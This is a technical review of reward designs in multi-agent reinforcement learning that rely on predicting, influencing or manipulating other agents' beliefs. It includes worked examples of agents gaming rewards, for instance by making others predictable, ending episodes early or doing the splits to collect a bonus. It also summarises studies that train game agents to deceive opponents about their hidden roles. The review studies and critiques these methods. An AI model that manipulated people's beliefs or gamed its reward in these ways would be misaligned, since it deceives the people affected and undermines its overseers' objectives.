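Even with a well-trained f, B can raise its reward by changing what A believes. Suppose the door is locked and B knows it. A has seen the lock with probability q. A's belief that the door is locked is 1 if it has seen the lock and 0.5 if it hasn't. If B can't tell whether A has seen the lock, its best prediction is the probability-weighted average of those two values, and the expected squared error is 0.25q(1 − q). This error is 0.0625 when q is one half, and zero when A has certainly seen the lock or certainly hasn't.

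B can therefore remove the error by showing A the door or by keeping A away from it. B can also watch A to find out whether A saw the lock, which makes A's belief predictable without changing it. All three strategies earn the same belief reward, but their value for the task is very different. Informing A helps if A is a teammate who needs to get through the door, while keeping A ignorant is better if A is a burglar. Watching may help in either case because what B learns can guide its next move, but it takes time that B could have spent on the task.

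B can also reduce its prediction error in easier ways. If B unlocks every door it passes, A's belief layer soon learns that doors are nearly always unlocked, and B has little left to predict. B can also stay near the start, where nobody has had time to learn anything. B also isn't penalised if its behaviour makes it harder to predict A's beliefs about facts that are not on the designer's list.

Whether agents learn any of this depends on how the task reward compares with the belief reward. In a task where B must know what A believes to succeed, watching A is worth B's time even without a belief reward, and the extra reward may help B discover this sooner. The risk is greater in tasks where the others' beliefs hardly matter, because there is little task reward to offset the belief reward's effect on how B spends its time.

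### Cross-entropy also rewards confidence

In the example of the half-informed agent, B does equally well under squared error with an ignorant A or an informed one. Under cross-entropy, B's reward rises with the chance that A knows the truth. B's best prediction is still the average of A's possible beliefs, but the expected error is 0.693 when A has certainly not seen the lock, 0.562 when the chance that A has seen it is one half, and zero when A certainly has.

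The difference arises because cross-entropy cannot fall below the entropy, or uncertainty, of the belief being predicted. Subtracting that entropy gives the KL divergence, which, like squared error, is zero for a perfect prediction.

| A's belief that the door is locked | Lowest possible cross-entropy | Lowest possible squared error | Lowest possible KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
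| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |

With two agents, if A's belief moves from 0.5 to 0.99 and B predicts it perfectly throughout, B gains about 0.32 per step before weighting by λ, even though B knows A's mind no better than before.

In a loss, cross-entropy and KL divergence give f the same gradient, because they differ only by the entropy of A's belief, which does not depend on the weights of f. Programs can therefore use cross-entropy, which is simpler. But the entropy does depend on what B does, so it affects the behaviour term. A designer who moves a cross-entropy error from the loss to the reward adds a bonus for other agents' confidence, perhaps unintentionally.

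A's confidence may be unjustified in a single episode, but over many episodes a well-trained A reaches 0.99 confidence only in situations where it is right 99 per cent of the time. If B keeps misleading A with the same trick, the belief layer learns that the evidence is unreliable and A becomes less confident. In the long run, B can dependably make A confident only by letting A find out the truth.

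That is a problem in physical deception, the game that Oguntola and colleagues used. Its better-informed team, the good agents, benefits from keeping the adversary uncertain about the target for as long as possible. If cross-entropy is used for the belief about the target, the good agents' belief reward is higher, all else being equal, when the adversary knows which landmark is the target. Squared error or KL divergence would remove this conflict.

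B's own confidence also affects the reward. Satsangi and colleagues prove that a reward for correct predictions approximates a reward for low uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question, the two rewards differ by at most 0.31 once a constant is subtracted. An agent with a prediction reward therefore has a reason to gather information. If agents do better with the 2023 reward on discrete beliefs, part of the improvement could come from gathering information about the environment rather than from predicting anyone's beliefs. Comparing cross-entropy with KL divergence in the same game would separate these two effects.

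### A penalty at every step makes short episodes attractive

Because the belief-prediction reward is never positive, B can avoid further penalties by ending the episode, if the task allows it.

Suppose B needs ten more steps to fetch a key worth 1, and its average belief penalty is 0.2 per step. With λ = 1, fetching the key returns 1 − 2 = −1 and leaving at once returns 0, so B should leave. The two options are equal at λ = 0.5, and below that fetching the key is better. A better f reduces the penalty and therefore the incentive to leave. A perfect prediction has no penalty under squared error, but under cross-entropy some penalty remains as long as any agent is uncertain.

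Researchers met this problem in imitation learning, where an agent earns reward when a classifier cannot tell its behaviour from an expert's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) observed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that some popular forms of this reward are always positive and others always negative. Agents with an always-positive reward may move in loops to prolong the episode. Early in training, when the reward is mostly negative because the classifier easily recognises an untrained agent, agents commonly end the episode early rather than learn to imitate the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues dealt with the bias by learning a reward for the state after an episode ends, a reward that other methods implicitly set to zero.

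Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, studied a bonus for acting randomly, which many algorithms use to encourage exploration. In their simplest test, an agent starts at one end of a chain of five positions, loses 0.05 per step and ends the episode by reaching the other end. At first the bonus is about 0.14 per step, so the agent gains a net 0.09 for each step it stays, and with a fixed bonus it hardly ever finished. Two changes each solved this: subtracting a running average from the bonus, or removing the bonus from the reward and keeping randomness only as a term in the policy update. Across a larger set of control tasks, the second change performed as well as the original method or better. Yu and colleagues note that any intrinsic reward can have the same side effect when episodes can end early.

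With a belief-prediction reward, subtracting the average penalty from each step's penalty would make an average step neutral. B would still have a reason to leave situations where A is unusually hard to predict, and would gain a reason to stay where A is unusually easy to predict. In the 2023 game, an episode ends when the adversary reaches either landmark, so the adversary can stop its penalties early.

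### When an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged

The unwanted incentives so far are cases of a wider problem, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, analysed for a single agent. They proved that a designer can add a reward for moving from state s to state s′ without changing which policies are best, whatever the task, if it has the form

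$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, not the weight of the residual loss, and the potential Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. They also proved a converse, that an added reward without this form makes a worse policy look best in some tasks, unless the designer can assume more about the environment.

The proof that such rewards are safe rests on cancellation. Over an episode, each state's potential enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. With discounting included, the sum is

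$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero when the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on the agent's starting state, so it cannot favour one policy over another.

The belief-prediction reward does not cancel in this way, because B is penalized for its error at every step. In a version of the hall and yard example, every episode lasts exactly ten steps, so none can end early, and B spends all ten in one place. The task reward is 0.10 per step in the yard and 0.08 in the hall. In the hall, B predicts A's belief perfectly. In the yard, A's belief is 0.2 in half of the episodes and 0.8 in the rest, and B cannot tell which. B's best prediction there is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.09 and gives a belief-prediction reward of −0.045 per step.

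| Place | Task return over ten steps | Belief return, λ = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yard | 1.00 | −0.45 | 0.55 |
| Hall | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

The yard is better for the task, but B learns to choose the hall once λ exceeds about 0.44. Training f further would not help, since 0.5 is already the best possible prediction.

A designer can make the belief reward safe by using minus the prediction error as the potential. Without discounting, B then loses 0.045 once when it enters the yard, loses nothing for staying, and gets the 0.045 back when it leaves or the episode ends. The yard's total is 1.00 again, and B prefers it. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, 2024) extends this idea to intrinsic rewards that depend on trained networks. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that the conversion subtracts all the accumulated intrinsic reward at the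 last step. The conversion requires that the reward at each step does not depend on the agent's later actions, which is true of B's prediction error. In two small grid worlds, Forbes found that converted rewards kept the agent from settling on an inferior policy and could speed up training.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) point out that the original guarantee is for a single agent. The cancellation still works if the other agents' policies stay fixed, because B then faces a single-agent problem, but during training those policies change along with B's. The guarantee also assumes a fixed potential, and the potential here changes whenever f or A's belief layer changes.

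Using a potential-based reward is also in tension with the purpose of the 2023 reward, because such a reward is designed to leave no lasting bias towards predictable states. It can only help B find the policy that is already best for the task. That would be enough for a designer who expects predicting beliefs to help with the task, but one who wants agents to stay predictable to one another for its own sake, even if they do worse at the task, has to accept a reward that changes which policy is best.

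### Setting the weight, the critic and the target

The right size of λ depends on how much the prediction error differs between an agent's options. In the last example, the hall was 0.045 better for belief prediction and 0.02 worse for the task, so the threshold was 0.02/0.045, or about 0.44. A large error that is the same everywhere does not affect B's choice in episodes of fixed length. A designer could estimate the differences in error from early training runs and set λ low enough that they seldom outweigh the task.

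If λ is reduced to zero during training, the last part of training uses only the task reward, but the agent may still keep behavior it learned earlier. In one of Yu and colleagues' experiments, a simulated two-legged robot learned after about a million steps to do the splits and stay on the ground, which prolonged the episode and collected more of the bonus for randomness. The bonus had decayed by about step 1.2 million, but the robot was still doing the splits at step 2 million.

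Rescaling can also cancel a decay in the reward that the designer was relying on. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) divided their curiosity bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its returns, to keep its scale consistent across games. With a belief-prediction reward, the errors shrink as f improves, and this division would enlarge the remaining differences again. B could then give as much weight to trivial errors late in training as it gave to serious ones at the start.

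Burda and colleagues also gave the critic two outputs, one for the return from the task and one for the return from the bonus. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a single output did slightly better when both returns stopped at the end of an episode. But having two outputs allowed them to use a different discount factor for each return, and to let the bonus return continue past "game over" into the next episode. In the belief case, letting the penalties continue into the next episode would weaken B's incentive to end episodes early, because B could not escape the penalties that way.

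Another option is to reward B for improving its predictions, as some curiosity methods do. An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because the error there never falls. Rewarding improvement avoids this, because the agent can't get better at predicting static. It would also stop B from being drawn to places where everyone already agrees. In the first example, where A's belief is 0.2 in the yard, B would get the bonus in the yard while f learned the correction, and would get no bonus in the hall. When A's belief varies unpredictably between 0.2 and 0.8, the bonus would stop once f had learned to predict 0.5, and B would then have no belief-related reason to prefer either place.

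Measuring the improvement after each new experience takes a lot of computation, however, and Burda and colleagues describe such methods as hard to scale. Rewarding improvement alone may also fail to teach good behaviour. Li (2026), in *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards*, trained agents with no task reward, and control agents rewarded for prediction error or for reducing it failed to learn good actions. A belief-prediction reward is added to a task reward, so this result is more a reason for caution about large values of λ than an objection to the idea.

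The beliefs that B has to predict keep changing, because A's belief layer improves during training and A's changing policy leads it to new observations. B's error can therefore rise even if the predictor f is no worse than before, and the critic's estimates of the belief return go out of date. Oguntola and colleagues limit this problem between opponents by holding one side's policy fixed while the other trains, and swapping every 100,000 steps, but teammates still change together. Satsangi and colleagues computed their prediction reward from a separate copy of the predictor to keep the learning targets stable. A slowly updated copy of A's belief layer could do the same for B, but B would then be rewarded for predicting beliefs that A held slightly earlier in training.

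## Experiments that reward an effect on others' expectations or beliefs

Oguntola and colleagues found that each side in their deception game did better when it received the belief-prediction reward, but one small game is weak evidence. Other researchers have run controlled experiments, mostly in harder games, that reward an agent for its effect on what others do, expect or believe. None of these experiments rewards the accuracy of a second-order belief, so their results are relevant to the 2023 proposal only to the extent that the mechanisms match.

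### Paying an agent to change what others do

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for changing other agents' actions. In the simplest version, agent k acts first and agent j sees what k did. The algorithm takes the probabilities that j's policy gives to its possible actions and compares them with j's average policy over everything k might have done instead. It finds that average by feeding k's alternative actions to j's network and weighting the results by how likely k was to take each one. The bonus for k is the KL divergence between the two:

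$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\left[\,p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{\tilde a^k} p(a^j \mid \tilde a^k, s^j)\,p(\tilde a^k \mid s^j)\right]$$

where s^j is what j observes. Suppose j heads for the orchard with probability 0.9 if k walks that way and 0.1 if k stands still, and k does each half the time. The average is 0.5, and k earns 0.37 whichever it does. If k always walked to the orchard, the average would be 0.9 as well and the bonus would be zero. An agent therefore earns influence by varying its behaviour in ways that others respond to. The formula takes no account of whether they respond to their own advantage. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the bonus is the same whether the influence helps the influencer, the target or neither.

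The researchers tested the bonus in two games for five agents, who earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while cleaning. In *Harvest*, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so picking too many ruins the orchard. In both games, each agent has an incentive to leave the cleaning or restraint to others, although all of them would do better if more cooperated.

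| Agents | Total reward in *Cleanup* | Total reward in *Harvest* |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier method that penalises unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated with a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

Every version beat the task reward alone, but no single version beat the earlier method in both games. Unlike the influence bonus, the earlier method requires agents to see one another's rewards. The main comparisons use the best settings from a random search, with five training runs each. For *Harvest*, the researchers discarded runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because having one fewer picker makes the orchard last longer and inflates the total. The advantage also held across the five best settings of each method.

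One *Cleanup* run shows how an influence bonus can affect beliefs without representing them. The influencer learned to move only when it was pursuing an apple. Its movement therefore signalled an apple beyond another agent's field of view, and the other agent changed course. In a separate test, one agent could free another from a box or ignore it and eat apples. Agents with the influence bonus opened the box in 88 per cent of episodes, and agents without it never did. Freeing a trapped agent is a good way to influence it, because an agent in a box has few ways to respond. The bonus would presumably also reward blocking another agent's path, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence need not be cooperative.

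They argue that influence through messages is safer. A listener trains only on its own task reward and can ignore messages that don't help it, so a speaker should gain influence only by sending useful messages. The more an agent responded to messages, the more task reward it tended to earn, with correlations of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest*. The researchers add that this may depend on the same agents meeting repeatedly, because a speaker that misleads its listeners loses influence over them in later encounters.

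The third version is the most relevant to the choice between a loss and a reward. Each agent learned its own model of the others from their observed actions, using a supervised cross-entropy loss, and used this model to estimate its influence. Control agents had the same model and loss but received no bonus for influence. They did better than ordinary agents, so learning to predict others helped by itself, and the agents that also received the bonus did better still. The experiment therefore supports combining a loss with a social reward, but it did not test a reward for accurate predictions.

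An agent can also earn this kind of bonus easily by staying close to others. To limit errors, the third version rewarded an agent only for influencing agents it could see, which the researchers recognise may encourage this behaviour. They mention an earlier system in which video game opponents, built to maximise their influence over the player's next state, mostly just stayed near the player. A belief-prediction reward could have the same effect, since an agent that follows another closely sees most of what the other agent sees.

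### Behaving as neighbours expect

The expectation-alignment reward of *ELIGN* pays agent i for ending up where its neighbours' view of the scene would suggest. With N(i) for the agents that i can see, including itself, the reward is

$$r_i = -\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \left\| o'_{i\cap j} - f_i(o_{i\cap j}, a_i)\right\|$$

where o_{i∩j} is the part of j's observation that i can also see, o′ is the same part one step later, and f_i is i's own prediction model, standing in for j's. In competitive games, a second version drops the minus sign and sums over visible adversaries instead, so that the agent earns more for surprising them.

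The model receives the action that i actually took, so the error measures whether that action had the consequences one would predict from the shared view, not whether j expected the action. An action that nobody expected carries no penalty if its consequences are easy to predict. This is slightly further from predicting beliefs than the idea of "matching expectations" suggests.

The researchers tested the reward in the same family of two-dimensional games as the 2023 paper. Agents saw only objects within 0.5 units of themselves in a world 2 units wide. Most experiments trained each agent separately, without a shared critic. The table gives the mean task reward and standard error over five training runs. The curiosity column shows the better of two curiosity bonuses.

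| Game | Task reward only | Curiosity | Match own expectation | Match team | Surprise adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 3 agents | 139 ± 14 | 134 ± 8 | 156 ± 5 | 141 ± 8 | – |
| Navigation, 4 unlike agents | 284 ± 13 | 286 ± 10 | 292 ± 9 | 312 ± 11 | – |
| Physical deception, 2 against 1 | 94 ± 9 | 85 ± 12 | 70 ± 5 | 102 ± 6 | 92 ± 4 |
| Predator and prey, 2 against 2 | −4.7 ± 2.4 | −3.6 ± 1.8 | −7.6 ± 2.6 | −7.7 ± 2.7 | −2.5 ± 1.7 |
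| Keep-away, 2 against 2 | 4.6 ± 3.3 | 11.9 ± 2.9 | 12.8 ± 4.3 | 3.0 ± 4.0 | 19.5 ± 5.1 |

Some form of the reward did best in every game, but the best form varied and several margins were small. Among these five games, only in keep-away did the best form beat the task reward alone by more than twice the standard error of the difference. In keep-away, agents hold a goal against adversaries who don't know which landmark it is. In a football exercise, surprising the adversaries also helped, raising the score from 0.020 to 0.025, each with a standard error of 0.001.

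Physical deception is the closest of these games to the 2023 test, although the good agents know the target from the start. Rewarding them for surprising the adversary did not help. Rewarding them for matching their teammates' expectations gave the best result, but by less than one standard error of the difference, perhaps because the good agents deceive best by covering both landmarks, which depends more on dividing the work than on confusing the adversary. If so, a reward that makes teammates easier to predict could improve deception without agents modelling what the adversary believes. An improvement in this game is therefore weak evidence that agents have learned what the adversary believes.

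The advantage of the *ELIGN* reward was less consistent when training used a critic with access to all the agents' observations. It still came first in both navigation games and in predator and prey, but the task reward alone came first in keep-away and in physical deception, where it scored 117 ± 11, compared with 102 ± 7 for the best form of *ELIGN*. This comparison is the more relevant one for a belief-prediction reward, which also needs centralised training.

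The reward also depends on a good prediction model. When the researchers added noise to the model's predictions, task performance tended to fall as the error grew, although the error accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in performance. With six dissimilar agents in the navigation game, curiosity did best, at 703 ± 19 against 647 ± 23. The researchers suspect that agents of different sizes and speeds are harder to predict, which makes the alignment signal misleading.

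### A penalty for disappointing a partner

A reward can also depend on what a partner expects to gain. *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* penalises an agent when its partner earns less than the agent thinks the partner expected:

$$r_i^{\text{guilt}} = -\theta \max(0,\; \phi_j - r_j)$$

Here r_j is what partner j earns, φ_j is agent i's estimate of what j expected to earn, and θ sets the strength of the penalty. Agent i calculates φ_j from its estimate of whether j will cooperate and its second-order belief about whether j expects i to cooperate.

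In the Stag Hunt, two hunters earn 40 each if both hunt the stag and 20 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts hares, that hunter earns 30 and the other earns nothing. Hunting the stag together and hunting hares together are both stable, but hunting hares is safer. Suppose hunter i thinks its partner expected to earn 25, and θ is 5. If both hunt hares, the partner gets 5 less than expected, so i's total is 20 − 5 × 5 = −5. If i hunts the stag alone, i earns 0 but has no penalty, because the partner gets 30. Since i does better by switching to the stag, hunting hares together is no longer stable, and only hunting the stag together is.

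In simulations, guilt-averse agents that updated their second-order beliefs cooperated more than those that did not, especially when both agents started out unlikely to cooperate. The method assumes that each agent learns after every game whether the other's policy was cooperative. It also needs some initial optimism, because if i thinks its partner expected no more than 20, hunting hares together does not disappoint the partner and carries no penalty. In this design, second-order beliefs influence behaviour by determining how much an outcome is worth. The belief-prediction reward instead depends on how accurate these beliefs are, and leaves the value of each outcome to the task.

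### Paying an agent to hide its role

Bayesian belief manipulation is closer to the 2023 method because it trains agents to predict what others believe and then rewards them for changing those beliefs. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) developed it in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* for *Rescue the General*, a game they built, inspired by Werewolf and Among Us. Four blue players know where a general is and must drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red player has to find and shoot him. A green player harvests trees and has no stake in the outcome. Only the red player can see the roles of nearby players, so blue players don't know whom to trust.

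Suppose the red player shoots the general. Whether this gives red away depends on what the observer makes of it. If a blue player knows that red can see the general, a shot in that direction is almost a confession. If the blue player doesn't know the general is there, it could be a shot at anything. Red therefore has to estimate how likely the observer thinks the action would be for a player of each role, as well as the observer's current belief about red's role. The method combines these estimates into

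$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{*}(a)}{\sum_{z} \pi_z(a)\,P(z)}$$

where π_z(a) is the probability of action a for a player of role z, as the observer would judge it, P(z) is the observer's current belief that the agent has role z, and the asterisk marks the agent's true role. By Bayes's rule, ρ is the factor by which the observer multiplies its belief in the true role after seeing the action. The agent earns −log ρ, which is positive when that belief falls.

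Suppose the observer is a blue player who knows only the team sizes. Of the five other players, one is red, one is green and three are blue, so its starting beliefs about each player's role are 0.2 for red, 0.2 for green and 0.6 for blue. The red player walks up to a tree, which a green player would do with probability 0.6 in that situation and a red or blue player with probability 0.1. The denominator is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.2, so ρ is 0.5. The observer's belief that the player is red falls to 0.1, and red earns 0.69. If red instead fires a shot, which a red player would do with probability 0.5 and the others with probability 0.1, ρ is 2.78. The belief rises to 0.56, and red loses 1.02. If the observer is already certain of red's role, its belief doesn't change, so ρ is 1 and red gets no reward or penalty for any action.

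If an observer's belief in the true role starts at b₀ and ends at b_T, and the estimates are exact, the undiscounted sum of these bonuses is log(b₀/b_T), whatever happened in between. Red therefore gains nothing by giving itself away and then recovering. The sum has the same structure as the potential-based rewards of Ng, Harada and Russell, with −log b as the potential. But this potential isn't zero when the game ends, so Red still has an incentive to finish unrecognised. Because the belief-manipulation reward counts each change in belief only once, it gives the agent much less reason to prolong or shorten a game than the belief-prediction reward does.

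The second-order predictions are trained with a supervised loss, the KL divergence between red's prediction of a blue player's belief about red's role and the belief that player's own network outputs. This is essentially the loss missing from the 2023 method's published equations. The predictor is in a separate network that is discarded after training, so here too the agent acts without an explicit estimate of what others believe.

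Aitchison and colleagues trained four runs with the bonus for red and four without it, each for 300 million agent interactions. They phased in the bonus and set its weight so that it made up about a quarter of red's reward in early tests. Blue players gave the players' true roles an average probability of 0.707 ± 0.07 without the bonus and 0.617 ± 0.08 with it (95 per cent confidence intervals). The researchers calculated that a blue player who knew its own role and the team sizes but observed nothing would score 0.659. They conclude that the deceptive red players left blue worse informed than if it had seen nothing. However, both confidence intervals include 0.659, so four runs per group are too few to establish this.

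The bonus had a modest effect on the game, raising red's average score from −8.71 ± 0.04 to −7.21 ± 0.58, and only at the end of training. Red scores −10 if blue rescues the general, 5 if time runs out and 10 if red kills him. Based on these averages, red avoided defeat in between 6 and 9 per cent of games without the bonus, and between 14 and 19 per cent with it. Blue took longer to learn to beat deceptive players but ended up equally good at it.

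Red players learned to deceive with the bonus but not with task reward alone. The green player, however, became deceptive without any bonus. The researchers suspect that once red had learned to pass for green, green had to avoid looking green to escape blue's hostility. They leave open whether a larger bonus would help red further or distract it from the general, and whether a bonus for honesty would help blue players find one another.

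The method relies on strong assumptions, including that observers update their beliefs roughly by Bayes's rule. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) rates the method's validity outside such games as near zero, because it needs discrete, visible actions and a stable group of agents with identifiable roles.

### Letting the task decide which way to move beliefs

A fixed bonus for concealment makes sense only when concealment helps. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) replaces it with a method in which the task reward determines whether the agent should hide or reveal its role. In opponent shaping, a learner takes account of how its behaviour will change the other agents. Earlier methods often did this by differentiating through another agent's learning step, which involves all the weights of its network. This method differentiates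 through the other agent's beliefs, which may be only two or three numbers.

They write Bayes's rule in a form that is easy to differentiate:

$$\mathbf{b}_{t+1} = \text{softmax}(\boldsymbol{\ell}_t + \log \mathbf{b}_t), \qquad \ell_t^z = \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, z)$$

The vector b holds the observer's belief in each possible role, and ℓ holds the log-probability of the agent's action under each role. The softmax function exponentiates its inputs and rescales the results to add up to 1, so this is the same as multiplying each belief by its likelihood and normalising. For the gunshot in the earlier example, it again gives a belief of 0.56 that the player is red.

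A second network, the belief critic, learns to predict the agent's future task reward from the agent's own observation and its estimates of what every observer believes. The algorithm applies the update k times, asks the critic how good the resulting beliefs are, and adjusts the policy to improve the answer:

$$L^k = -V_\phi(o_{t+k}, \hat{\mathbf{B}}_{t+k})$$

Here B̂ is the table of estimated beliefs, with one row per observer. The critic's weights stay fixed in this step, so the gradient reaches the policy only through the beliefs. If red tends to lose once blue suspects it, the critic assigns a low value to being suspected, and the gradient makes actions that raise suspicion less likely. If an agent benefits when allies recognise it, the gradient makes actions that help them do so more likely. The algorithm adds this gradient to the ordinary PPO update as a correction, and the agent receives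 no bonus.

All the roles share one policy network, so the gradient could make red less conspicuous by making blue or green players behave more like red, instead of changing how red behaves. In some runs, Sane and colleagues therefore let the correction change only the part of the network that belongs to the agent's own role. The 2023 method blocks gradients from the first-order belief network for a similar reason.

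The correction also weakens as observers become more certain of the agent's role. If b is an observer's belief in the agent's true role, the derivative of b with respect to that role's log-likelihood is b(1 − b), which is 0.25 when the observer is undecided (b = 0.5) and about 0.01 when it is 99 per cent sure.

#### How errors accumulate

The agent seldom knows exactly what an observer sees, so its estimate of the observer's belief will be wrong to some extent. Let ε be the largest error in any of the log-probabilities at any step. If the agent starts with the right estimate, Sane and colleagues prove that after k steps

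$$\left\|\hat{\mathbf{b}}_{t+k} - \mathbf{b}_{t+k}\right\|_1 \le 2k\varepsilon$$

where the left side adds up the absolute errors over all roles. The proof is short. Applying the update k times amounts to adding up all the log-probabilities and applying softmax once. The sum is off by at most kε, and softmax can turn an error of that size into a total error of at most twice as much.

With ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.2 after one step, 0.6 after three and 1.0 after five. Two probability distributions can't differ by more than 2, so the bound guarantees nothing once kε reaches 1. A similar bound on the gradient contains a term that grows with the square of k, and this bound becomes much weaker when any role's probability is close to zero. Looking further ahead can therefore reveal more of an action's consequences but make the estimate of them less reliable.

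#### Results in three games

The researchers compared their method with plain PPO and with belief manipulation in three games: *Rescue the General*, a five-player version of Avalon and a simple coin-collecting game. In Avalon, two spies try to sabotage missions without the three loyal players identifying them. Most runs used the agent's own observation in place of each observer's. Two sets of Avalon runs instead used a small network, trained on the observers' actual observations, to estimate each observer's view separately. The table gives win rates for the hidden-role games and the agent's return for the coin game, with standard errors.

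| Method | Avalon | *Rescue the General* | Coin game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0.343 ± 0.032 | 0.101 ± 0.042 | −4.96 ± 0.15 |
| Belief manipulation | 0.243 ± 0.098 | 0.047 ± 0.011 | −5.31 ± 0.29 |
| Belief shaping, 1 step | 0.363 ± 0.110 | 0.185 ± 0.073 | −5.00 ± 0.25 |
| Belief shaping, 3 steps | 0.423 ± 0.088 | 0.205 ± 0.138 | −5.01 ± 0.20 |
| Belief shaping, 5 steps | 0.413 ± 0.039 | 0.066 ± 0.016 | −4.23 ± 0.85 |
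| 1 step, separate estimate per observer | 0.557 ± 0.048 | – | – |
| 3 steps, separate estimate per observer | 0.507 ± 0.012 | – | – |

The clearest result comes from Avalon, with separate estimates for each observer. The three runs with one step of lookahead won 49, 53 and 65 per cent of their games, while the best plain PPO run won 40 per cent. It makes sense that separate estimates help there, because an agent among both allies and enemies may want different observers to believe different things. However, the table has no belief-manipulation runs with the same estimates, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from modelling each observer and how much from letting the task determine the direction.

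The other differences are less certain. In *Rescue the General*, belief shaping with three steps of lookahead had twice the win rate of plain PPO, but the standard error of its win rate is larger than the gain. At five steps the win rate fell to 0.066. The researchers explain this with the error bound, which implies that such a fall is likely in a game with complicated visual observations. But the drop is only about one standard error of the difference, and there was no such collapse in Avalon. In the coin game, where the agent's role changes every episode and its movements reveal little about that role, no method clearly beat plain PPO.

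Sane and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can be small or noisy compared with the ordinary policy gradient, and that amplifying it can make play worse if the critic or the belief estimates are wrong. They tested agents against opponents that had trained alongside them, so they do not know whether the strategies would work against unfamiliar opponents.

### Why the two papers disagree about belief manipulation

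Aitchison and colleagues found that a bonus for belief manipulation helped red slightly. Sane and colleagues report that agents did worse with the bonus than without it, in the same game and in two others. They attribute this to the fixed objective, because an agent that tries to look innocent at every step becomes so cautious that its caution gives it away. This could be right, but win rates alone can't confirm it, because an agent that hides successfully but never does its task would lose just as often.

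The results may not really conflict. In Avalon, the three belief-manipulation runs won 44, 15 and 14 per cent of their games, and the best of them did better than every plain PPO run. In both hidden-role games, the belief-manipulation runs fell short of plain PPO by an average of only about one standard error of the difference. The earlier paper's positive result is statistically stronger, though it comes from only four runs per group.

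The papers also measure success differently. Aitchison and colleagues report red's score, which includes 5 points when time runs out. Sane and colleagues report win rates, and red wins by killing the general. A red player that hides well and lets time run out would score higher but might win less often. Both results could therefore be correct, and a bonus for concealment might produce both.

Other differences in the set-up could matter as well:

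- Sane and colleagues describe a version of the game in which players can vote near a body or a vote button, which gives suspicion a direct cost. Aitchison and colleagues built a voting system but left it out, because their agents never learned to use it well.
- The earlier benefit appeared only late in training, and the papers count training differently: 300 million agent interactions in one, 150 million environment steps in the other.
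- Aitchison and colleagues tested each run against opponents from all eight runs, whereas Sane and colleagues tested agents against the opponents they had trained with.

In *Rescue the General*, the lone red player has no teammates, so it can hide its role from everybody without harming coordination. But a spy in Avalon has a partner, and a bonus summed over all observers also rewards the spy for hiding its role from that partner, unless the partner already knows it.

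Sane and colleagues also call belief manipulation short-sighted because it calculates the bonus separately at each step. This criticism is only partly fair. PPO trains agents on the sum of future rewards, so an agent can learn to accept a small loss now for better concealment later. Aitchison and colleagues put deception into the reward for this reason. However, the agent cannot learn from the bonus that concealment is sometimes the wrong goal.

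### Paying for direction and paying for accuracy

Oguntola and colleagues' formula rewards only accuracy, whether or not the agent influenced the belief, although they describe the reward as "predicated on influencing the internal beliefs of other agents". The tree and gunshot examples show how this differs from rewarding belief manipulation. The table gives the reward for one observer, before any weighting, and assumes that the players' roles are on the designer's list of beliefs.

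| | Red walks to a tree | Red fires a shot |
|---|---|---|
| Observer's belief that the player is red | Falls from 0.20 to 0.10 | Rises from 0.20 to 0.56 |
| Belief manipulation | +0.69 | −1.02 |
| Belief prediction with KL divergence, perfect predictor | 0 | 0 |
| Belief prediction with cross-entropy, perfect predictor | −0.90 | −0.94 |
| Belief prediction with KL divergence, predictor that expects no change | −0.38 | −0.31 |

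An agent that predicts the observer's beliefs perfectly earns the same belief-prediction reward whether it deceives the observer or confesses, except under cross-entropy. There the reward is slightly higher for the tree, but only because the observer ends up a little more certain, mostly of the wrong role. The last row shows an agent that has not yet learned how others interpret its actions. It loses reward whenever it changes anyone's beliefs, and in this example it loses more for the successful deception. Early in training, a belief-prediction reward can therefore discourage the behaviour that a belief-manipulation reward encourages.

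The reward for accuracy doesn't favor making others' beliefs more or less accurate, so it will not make an agent hide from its allies, which is the fault that Sane and colleagues find in belief manipulation. For the same reason, the success that Aitchison and colleagues report isn't evidence for this reward, since their bonus worked by making blue less accurate about who was who. If the 2023 reward improves deception, it must do so indirectly. For example, it might lead agents to situations where they learn something useful about their opponent, and the task reward would then have to teach them how to use it.

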